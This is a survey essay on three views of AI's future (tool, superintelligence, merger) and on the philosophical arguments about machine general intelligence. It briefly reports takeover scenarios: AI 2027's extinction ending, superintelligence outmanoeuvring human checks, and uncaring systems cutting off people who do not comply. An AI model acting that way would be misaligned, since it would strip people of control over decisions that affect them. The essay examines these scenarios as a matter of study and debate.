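# Three views of AI's future: a bounded tool, a path to superintelligence, or a merger with humanity

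## The three views and where they disagree

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people need intelligence for, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each program did one such task. The large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from huge amounts of text, can do many, and they keep getting better. People disagree about where this leads, and most who have thought about it hold one of three views.

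Supporters of the tool view expect AI to remain a bounded tool that people use, though perhaps one as powerful as electricity. Supporters of the superintelligence view expect machines to match people at nearly all mental work early on and far surpass them soon afterwards, possibly endangering humanity. The main proponent of the merger view is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will join their minds to machines and share in the growth of intelligence. He expects this to happen in 2045.

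The views overlap. Kurzweil, who predicts a merger, also expects human-level AI by 2029, and some people who fear superintelligence would like to merge with machines to keep up. Each view is a series of claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next, so it is easier to compare the claims than the people.

### AGI, superintelligence and singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, traces the term to around 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a program that can play chess but do little else. In the same year, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the idea more precise as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under that definition, a system can have more or less of this ability,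 with no set threshold.

Later definitions of artificial general intelligence set different thresholds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) requires only that a system match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and deliberately leaves the definition loose. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with grades. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists them as "No AI", followed by emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The grades are based on what a system can do, not how it does so.

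People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived simply because they define it differently. They argued over this when OpenAI released a model called o3 in spring 2025. Two people could agree on every fact about o3, including that it writes code, solves hard mathematics problems and discusses law, but could not take over most of the work people do. If one uses "AGI" as Goertzel did, to draw a contrast with chess programs, she will say it has arrived, while someone who uses the term as Amadori and colleagues do will say it has not.

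The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to that dispute in *AGI is not a milestone*, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. If AGI were so momentous, they asked, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it? They concluded that a company's declaration of AGI, by any definition, would give nobody a reason to act differently. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends dropping the term. She suggests that people who use it to predict a sudden change should name the milestone they expect to trigger that change, such as the full automation of AI research.

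Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Amadori and colleagues note that some people set the bar higher still, at the combined intelligence of humanity. Most people who hold the superintelligence view think it would be reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. If this process speeds up progress sharply, it is called an intelligence explosion.

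"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Fisher and Severini count nine overlapping theories of it. They trace the idea to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, while Yudkowsky (2007) credits the word to the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who meant a point beyond which nobody can predict what happens. Kurzweil means the transformation he dates to 2045, when human and machine intelligence have merged.

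### The superintelligence view

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view into three claims, though he doubts them. The first is that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

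The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the intelligence explosion, that a machine better than people at designing machines would design its own successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, described the expected result in 2007: "The ascent rapidly surges upward and creates superintelligence". Bostrom developed the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues turned it into a story with specific dates, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The *AI 2027* side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with superintelligence among the possibilities, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by the two opposed teams.

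The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous needs a further premise, that people will not know how to control it. Making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend is called alignment. The best-known statement of the fear came from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Amadori and colleagues point out that many people at the leading AI companies accept the argument up to superintelligence but still expect alignment to work.

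The view that AI leads to superintelligence also allows that people can change the course of events, and it predicts superintelligence soon only if nobody intervenes. *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox describe a later scenario from Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment.

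### The merger view

Kurzweil bases his predictions on the history of information technologies, which he claims improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and extrapolates the trend to date future advances. According to *Three AI Futures* (2025), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, he predicts that machines will pass a demanding test of human-level thinking by 2029, that robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream will carry out repairs and communication there by the late 2030s, and that the singularity will come by 2045.

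Much of this concerns machines, and someone who holds the superintelligence view could accept a good part of it. Kurzweil differs in claiming that whatever comes out of the merger will still be us. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he treats AI as an extension of humans because humans made it: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." (He also advises Subsense, a company working on brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals into it.) The philosopher Susan Schneider disputes that we would still be ourselves. She warns in the same article that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you. If she is right, a merger could succeed technically even though none of the people who merged survived it.

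The merger view is also compatible with an intelligence explosion. In 2007, Yudkowsky gave the example of people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. But the merger view is right only if the human part of the combination keeps up.

### Four forms of the tool view

The tool view is the least unified of the three. People support it with four different arguments, and a fact that refutes one may not affect another.

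One position is that nobody can build AGI. Fisher and Severini trace it to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who, on their reading, think that only biological evolution produces intelligence. *Three AI Futures* bases its argument on computing. It says that Kurzweil simply assumes intelligence is computable, even though some of what goes into it, such as common sense and practised skill, is knowledge that nobody knows how to describe, measure and represent for a computer. That argument shows only that nobody knows how yet, but elsewhere the column states categorically, "Machines cannot care about anything."

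Others think AGI is possible but distant. Amadori and colleagues collect statements of this view from several well-known researchers. Andrew Ng said that "AGI is many decades away", and Yann LeCun said that it would take "years, if not decades". They all argue that enlarging today's systems will not be enough and that some unknown breakthrough is missing. François Chollet, also on the list, accepted that scaling would keep bringing improvements and might automate many jobs, but denied that it would produce intelligence.

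In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a different view, which readers often confuse with one of the two above. They wrote that AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. Their argument allows for rapid advances in capability, because benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, and use spreads slowly through firms, professions and laws, a process called diffusion.

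They followed the essay with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), largely to clear up this confusion. "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics", they wrote. Interest in their essay had surged after GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. They found this strange because, in their view, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept their argument. Their forecast of slow effects rests on diffusion, though they also use some arguments from the other routes. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they judge the field nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

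The tool view can also rest on choice, since someone might think AGI feasible, near and quick to act on the world, and still want people to build only tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a little of this view, because it offers "normal technology" as a prescription as well as a description and a prediction. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, comes close to basing his view on choice alone. Fortune quotes him as writing that AI systems have no innate preferences or underlying motivations, and "that is how they must remain". He was writing there about machine consciousness. He is optimistic about capability, and Fisher and Severini place him among the firmest believers in a coming transformation. No forecast of capability could refute this version of the tool view, because it is about what people should build.

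### Other ways to divide the field

Tool, superintelligence and merger make one division among several. Other authors cut the field differently because they were asking something else.

In 2007 Yudkowsky separated three schools that all used the word singularity, according to why each expected enormous change. The Accelerating Change school, with Kurzweil as its chief advocate, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The Event Horizon school, Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before. The Intelligence Explosion school, Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that smarter minds will make still smarter ones. These modest versions support one another, but each school also has a bold version, and the bold versions conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's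 law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. A bold believer in the event horizon must object that nobody can predict such minds, and a bold believer in the explosion must object that progress will by then have outrun the curve. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". His scheme is useful for separating Kurzweil's view from the superintelligence view, but it omits the tool view.

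Amadori and colleagues care about security, so they sort views of AI by who ends up with power. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence keeps control of it and can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work, possibly nearly all of it, but states, markets and human owners remain. The replacement doctrine is the closest to the tool view, though considerably wider, and the merger view does not appear. The same person can also appear under more than one doctrine. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a source for the dominance doctrine, then for his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and then as an author who embodies the replacement doctrine. They admit that the boundaries between doctrines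 are porous. They also work at ControlAI and Conjecture and finish by calling for international agreements on AI risk, which may explain why they describe the two doctrines about superintelligence so much more sharply than the third.

*Three AI Futures* divides speculation into the Merger, the Utopia (machines run businesses and finally governments, and everything becomes nearly free) and Agentic AI (autonomous programs provide useful services). The column dismisses the first two as unlikely. It warns of an "automation singularity", in which uncaring systems set goals for whole organisations and cut off people who do not comply. None of this requires AGI, so even under the tool view, AI may take decisions out of human hands if enough institutions rely on it. The column is less reliable on Kurzweil. It says that his first singularity book predicted machines would replace humanity, and that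 only his 2024 sequel turned this into a merger. Fisher and Severini, citing the first book in detail, find the fusion of human and artificial intelligence already there, and its subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, supports their reading.

Fisher and Severini use two camps rather than three. Transformationalists, including both Kurzweil and Bostrom, expect AGI to remake society, and sceptics do not. Their more original distinction is between strong and weak versions of each position. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely if certain conditions hold. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast the long run but expect a different trajectory, while strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, distrust such forecasts altogether. The three views do not distinguish people by how sure they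 are, yet two people with the same forecast may want very different policies if one of them is certain.

Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), divides the debate most simply, by whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of a two-way split, because they regard their position and that of *AI 2027* as two coherent worldviews and warn that a mixture may be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Williams mixes them. He observes that each claim in the superintelligence view combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and he accepts the direction but doubts the speed and scale. That seems consistent, because speeds come in degrees and a person need not choose between three years and thirty.

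### Six questions

Six questions separate the views. The table gives the typical answers, and individual authors depart from them.

| Question | Tool view | Superintelligence view | Merger view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can machines have general intelligence? | No, or not for a long time; those who expect slow effects or rely on choice can say yes | Yes | Yes |
| How soon? | Never, or in decades; if effects are slow, the date matters little | Within about a decade unless people prevent it | By 2029 |
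| Does progress feed on itself? | Not enough to overcome limits in the outside world | Yes, explosively | Yes, along a steady exponential |
| How fast does society change? | Over decades | Very soon after superintelligence arrives | Faster and faster, up to 2045 |
| Who keeps control? | People and their institutions | Perhaps no human | People who have merged with machines |
| Can humans be upgraded? | Through better tools, outside the body | Perhaps, but machines may outrun them | Yes; everything depends on it |

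A "no" to the first question rules out an intelligence explosion among machines but leaves the last question open. Fisher and Severini note that if only biology can produce intelligence, adding devices to biological minds is the one remaining way to get more of it. Someone who agrees with Searle about computers could therefore still hope for part of what Kurzweil promises.

Fisher and Severini offer a simple way to describe whether progress will speed itself up. Let *B* be the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that new technology must get past, and *I* the growth of innovations that get past them. If *B* > *I*, progress stagnates. If *B* = *I*, it continues at a steady rate. If *B* < *I*, each innovation makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating, as both Kurzweil and believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

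The two best-known camps disagree about how much recursive self-improvement matters. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats it as a crux and was surprised at how little Narayanan and Kapoor had written about it. In their guide, they reply that the limits on powerful AI lie outside the systems, so no improvement in technical design can remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The camps also disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it is particularly hard to keep AI in check without first aligning it, whereas those who fear extinction think a superintelligence would outmanoeuvre any such check.

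Fisher and Severini doubt that science can settle the questions they consider basic: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether growth will stay exponential. They may be right about the broadest versions of these questions, but people will live to see answers to narrower ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that AGI is a property of a system together with its surroundings, so no laboratory could produce it just by enlarging a model, and that building a strong form of it would take long feedback from the real world. In their Asterisk article with the *AI 2027* team, they accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

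## Arguments that machines cannot have general intelligence

If machines cannot have general intelligence, the superintelligence view is wrong, and there is no need to debate when superintelligence will arrive. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to show that general intelligence in machines is impossible in principle.

An argument that machines cannot have general intelligence supports the tool view only if it rules out machines that do all cognitive work, because AI's effects on the world come from what machines do, whether or not they have an inner life. Ruling out only machines that are conscious or built in a particular way is not enough. A writer in the online magazine The Hinternet acknowledged a related mistake in an earlier essay that had called AGI impossible. The essay first defined AGI as a system that can perform "any intellectual task that a human can do", but then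 dropped the word "intellectual" and so allowed examples such as small boys who say "bow!" instead of "cow!" to tease their mother. A machine that never teases anybody might still keep the accounts, write the software and run the laboratory.

### The argument from physical brains

The main argument on the other side is that some machine could have general intelligence because brains are physical systems, and they think. Physical systems follow laws, so a machine that followed the same laws as a brain would do what a brain does.

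In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two arguments that people can build a machine with human-level intelligence. In the first, he argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (copy its workings closely in another medium), and that the emulation will be an AI. In the second, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too. Both arguments assume that no catastrophe, ban or loss of interest stops the work, and Chalmers allowed centuries for it. He set aside whether the machine would be conscious, since its behaviour would have the same consequences either way.

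Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) considers the objection that digital computers may be unable to imitate a nervous system, because nerves vary continuously and computers move in steps. Turing answered that a digital machine can approximate a continuous one so closely that a questioner could not tell their answers apart.

The argument establishes less than its supporters sometimes want. It does not show that the machine would be an ordinary computer or that anybody now alive will see it, and evolution took billions of years to produce intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this point: "possible in principle bakes no bread". But anyone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible has to say where the argument fails, and the critics disagree about where.

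### Dreyfus on know-how

In the early 1960s most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, later held that such symbol manipulation was necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the field's results for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and was unimpressed. Newell and Simon's chess program, for example, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

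Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that digital computers programmed with rules would manage only the simpler kinds of intelligent activity, because much intelligent activity depends on abilities that no set of rules can capture. A strong chess player senses that one side of the board matters before examining any move there. Someone solving a puzzle sees which features are essential and ignores the rest. A listener understands an ambiguous sentence in the sense that fits the occasion, without considering the other meanings. Dreyfus argued that rules cannot capture these abilities because a rule applies only in a context. The programmer must add facts to fix the context, then further facts to show which of those matter, and so on without end.

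Turing had answered a version of this argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as those that govern a nerve. People may obey laws of behaviour even if they have no complete set of rules of conduct, and a machine needs only laws of behaviour.

The better reply comes from Dreyfus himself, who wrote that progress on the harder activities must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart, describe an early attempt at one. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was a network of artificial neurons that learned to sort patterns from examples, with nobody supplying the rules. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then proved that perceptrons with a single layer could not feasibly compute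 some simple properties, such as whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. Their proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, but most researchers gave up on those too. (Papert also wrote a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments". He thus managed to dismiss both the objection and the kind of machine that would get round it.)

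The Communications of the ACM column on AI futures still relies on Dreyfus's premise when it objects that nobody knows how to represent the "background of obviousness" for a computer. Perhaps nobody does, but today's language models are neural networks, and through training, such networks can acquire regularities that their designers could never write down. In *Alchemy and AI*, a lecture on Dreyfus's paper, Wollowski (2024) judged that, of the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant, neural networks had overtaken people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition but not in problem solving.

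Dreyfus did not think that neural networks resolved his objections. He later argued that a machine could pick out what is relevant as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs. This is again a condition on how to build the machine. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) still proposed a remedy, which was to follow Martin Heidegger's philosophy of everyday skilled activity more closely. If he was right throughout, he ruled out one way of building general intelligence, and his arguments support the tool view only as long as engineers build that way.

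Fodor later recast the worry as one about computing time. A mind that learns a new fact must work out which of its other beliefs the fact affects, and in general this calculation becomes too long to carry out. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Fodor did not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. If people get by on rough solutions, machines may be able to as well.

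### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's argument from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is probably the best known of all, and it has the least bearing on the tool view. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. The argument then runs:

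1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their shape.
2. A mind has thoughts that are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shape is not enough to give them meaning, as the room shows.
4. So running a program is not, by itself, enough for having a mind.

Most critics attack the third step. They agree that the man understands no Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that may understand it as a whole. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics reply that the memorised program might then support an understanding of Chinese that the man himself cannot access, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

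Answering the test question doesn't require settling whether Searle is right. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room could do professional translation work. If a program could give such answers on every subject, it could do all the cognitive work that people do in writing. Searle's conclusion would still stand, because he denies that the program understands, not that it can perform.

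Searle left room for conscious machines. In 1980 he accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and denied only that running a program was enough to supply those powers. Even if his argument is sound, it cannot support the view that AI will remain a bounded tool, though it is important for the moral status of AI and for anyone who hopes to live on as software.

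### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by mechanical rules. For any such system *F* that can do basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then *F* cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

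The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If a machine matched all of a mathematician's reasoning, it would correspond to some formal system *F*, because it works mechanically. The mathematician could follow Gödel's proof and see that *G*, the Gödel sentence of *F*, is true, but the machine could not prove *G*. So the mathematician could do something that the machine could not, and the same would be true of any proposed machine.

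The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can "see that *G* is true". Gödel's proof shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional too. To assert *G*, she has to know that *F* is consistent, and by hypothesis *F* describes all her mathematical reasoning. It is unclear how she could know this. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that he found evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. If human reasoning is inconsistent somewhere, Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a machine that imitates it, including its mistakes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the objection about consistency in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

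Penrose answered that he meant the reasoning mathematicians would stand by after correcting their mistakes. But nobody has shown that this idealised reasoning is consistent either, or that mathematicians could know that it is. Turing's 1950 reply also holds up well. He wrote that finding a question one machine cannot answer does not defeat all machines at once, and that people often answer questions wrongly themselves.

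Even if the argument were sound, it would give the tool view very little support. It would rule out a computer that exactly matched human mathematical insight, but it shows only that such a computer could not prove a peculiar sentence about itself. An engineer could add the consistency of *F* as a new axiom, and the enlarged system would prove *G*. The new system would have an unprovable sentence of its own, but that would hardly keep it from doing an accountant's job, or even most of a mathematician's. Penrose thinks this gap between humans and computers exists in all understanding, which would matter far more, but Gödel's theorem does not establish that. Guerzhoy also notes that Penrose leaves room for human thought to be computation in some wider sense that no ordinary computer can match. If it is, a machine that used the same physics might think.

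### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A bolder claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible, comes from the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which had a second edition in 2025. Its authors, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, have restated it against their critics:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which evolves, depends on context and is never in equilibrium.
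2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They support the second step with ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over time along a single history equals the average across all possible histories. They argue that complex systems are not ergodic. They borrow an illustration from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged across many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a single gambler who keeps playing wins about as often as she loses, so her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth across gamblers is about 130 times the starting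 stake, while the typical gambler has about 0.5% of her stake left.

A developer trains a machine learning system on past examples and expects it to do well on later ones drawn from the same distribution. If human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, the later cases come from a different distribution, and the system is not guaranteed to do well on them.

That is true, but the lack of a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model, since a line of arithmetic was enough. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, complexity must be what prevents the modelling, and the formal treatment of ergodicity does not show that it does. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex, yet people already build machines that work in that world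 with partial models. To reach their conclusion, they would need to show that partial models can never be good enough for all cognitive work.

The brain is also a problem for their argument. They are materialists, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. They must therefore accept that the brain is a physical system that copes with an open world, and it evolved and works without anyone having a complete mathematical model of it. It is hard to see why engineers would need such a model, since a program can handle new situations well without being a model of a person.

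Landgrebe and Smith respond to the most exact form of the argument from physical brains, which rests on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If a brain is such a system, the computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that how a closed system evolves depends on its starting state and its Hamiltonian, a quantity that describes its energy, and that nobody could measure the former or specify the latter for some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would reproduce only one history of one brain and could not predict an open environment.

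The point about measurement is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but people who hope to emulate brains expect to work at a coarser level, such as neurons. The point about a single history fails because a simulation of one competent engineer, connected to real problems, would be about as useful as a real one without having to forecast the universe.

Most importantly, they concede that their thesis is compatible with simulability in principle, and deny only that people could ever obtain the necessary models. This reduces "mathematically impossible" to "unobtainable", which is a prediction about future science and engineering. The argument does pass the test, because it would rule out a machine that does all cognitive work, however people built it. If it were sound, it would be enough to establish the tool view. But they assert its second and third steps more than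 they prove them. They also predict that language models will fail on material unlike their training data, which experiments can check.

### The intractability theorem

Neural networks can represent an enormous range of behaviour. A large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, this does not show that training would ever find the right network. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that it would not. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and do not dispute that brains are physical, but they deny that anyone could find the program in a realistic time.

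They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who enjoys ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations and the behaviours that people show in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves like a person. The bar is very low. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that people might show in situation *s*, a program *A* has to satisfy

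Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

*A* must pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than blind guessing would. The margin, ε(*n*), may shrink as *n*, the complexity of the situations, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

The proof is by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, if certain standard assumptions of computer science hold, this task is intractable, which means that no method can do it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Suppose that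 Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. One could run it on the examples from the puzzle, then test the resulting programs on fresh examples to see whether any beat guessing. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she cannot have a fast method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in this proof. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves), and a method might learn it while failing on stranger distributions. The proof does show that no method learns every distribution of this kind, but computer scientists have known roughly that since the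 1980s. Turing gave an example in 1950, a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would answer next.

Guerzhoy shows the mistake by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, which neural networks were doing well by 2012. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

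To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody knows how to do. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, such as the output of a person encrypting messages by hand. But if the data include the person's working, the problem may become easy, and if the data leave out a secret key, the problem is hard for a reason unrelated to intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to allow for learning systems whose design happens to suit the task, as the design of the early ImageNet networks suited pictures. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and his argument leaves open the possibility that it is not.

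The low bar creates a further difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, because existing systems seem to beat guessing by a wide margin. A chatbot's reply to a question is often sensible, while a random string of letters almost never is. The researchers respond that success is possible in simple situations, that errors become overwhelming as complexity grows, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough. But the theorem does not specify the problem size at which errors become overwhelming. Without that, and without a proof about human behaviour in particular, it cannot establish whether ordinary office work is complex enough to cause such errors.

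If someone repaired the theorem, it would rule out learning to behave like a person from examples of people's behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues extend it to whole capacities such as language and reasoning, which would be a serious obstacle for systems trained mainly on human text. But a machine can do a job well without doing it as a person would. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself, without needing to play like a human. So a repaired theorem would support the tool view only if behaving like a human were the only way to do human-level work.

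Many less formal doubts about language models also concern what the models can learn. Yann LeCun, for example, says that intelligence needs an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could contain such a model, but it may not be able to learn one from text alone. If LeCun is right, engineers need other data or another design.

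Guerzhoy also points out that physical processes on Earth produced people who talk. If no physical process can feasibly do this, then either the standard assumptions about which problems are hard are wrong, or human beings are a fantastically improbable accident. This argument does not refute the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour and had to produce only one kind of mind. But it does weaken the larger claim that van Rooij and colleagues draw from the theorem, that creating human-level cognition is intractable in itself. Evolution took billions of years to produce human cognition, so a supporter of the tool view can still argue that AGI is a very long way off.

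## The theory of an intelligence explosion

Building a machine as intelligent as a human would not by itself produce superintelligence. Those who expect superintelligence to follow quickly think it will come from recursive self-improvement. They first defended this idea with a short verbal argument, and more recently with equations borrowed from economics.

### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

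*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good's premises allow each improvement to be smaller than the last. If the first adds 50 points on some scale, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on, the machines keep getting better but never gain more than 100 points in total.

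Vernor Vinge broadened the idea and put a date on it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely linked to computers or in people with improved brains. He argued by analogy that it would speed up progress. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds better than ours might be faster than us by a similar margin.

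David Chalmers, whose case for the possibility of AI came up in the last section, set out the explosion argument premise by premise in the same 2010 paper:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than any human.
4. So there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.

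Each of Chalmers's premises assumes that nothing stops the work, as in his arguments for human-level AI. He supported the second premise by arguing that if engineers reach human level with better algorithms or more computing power, they can probably keep improving them. Parents also produce human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend their method to produce greater intelligence.

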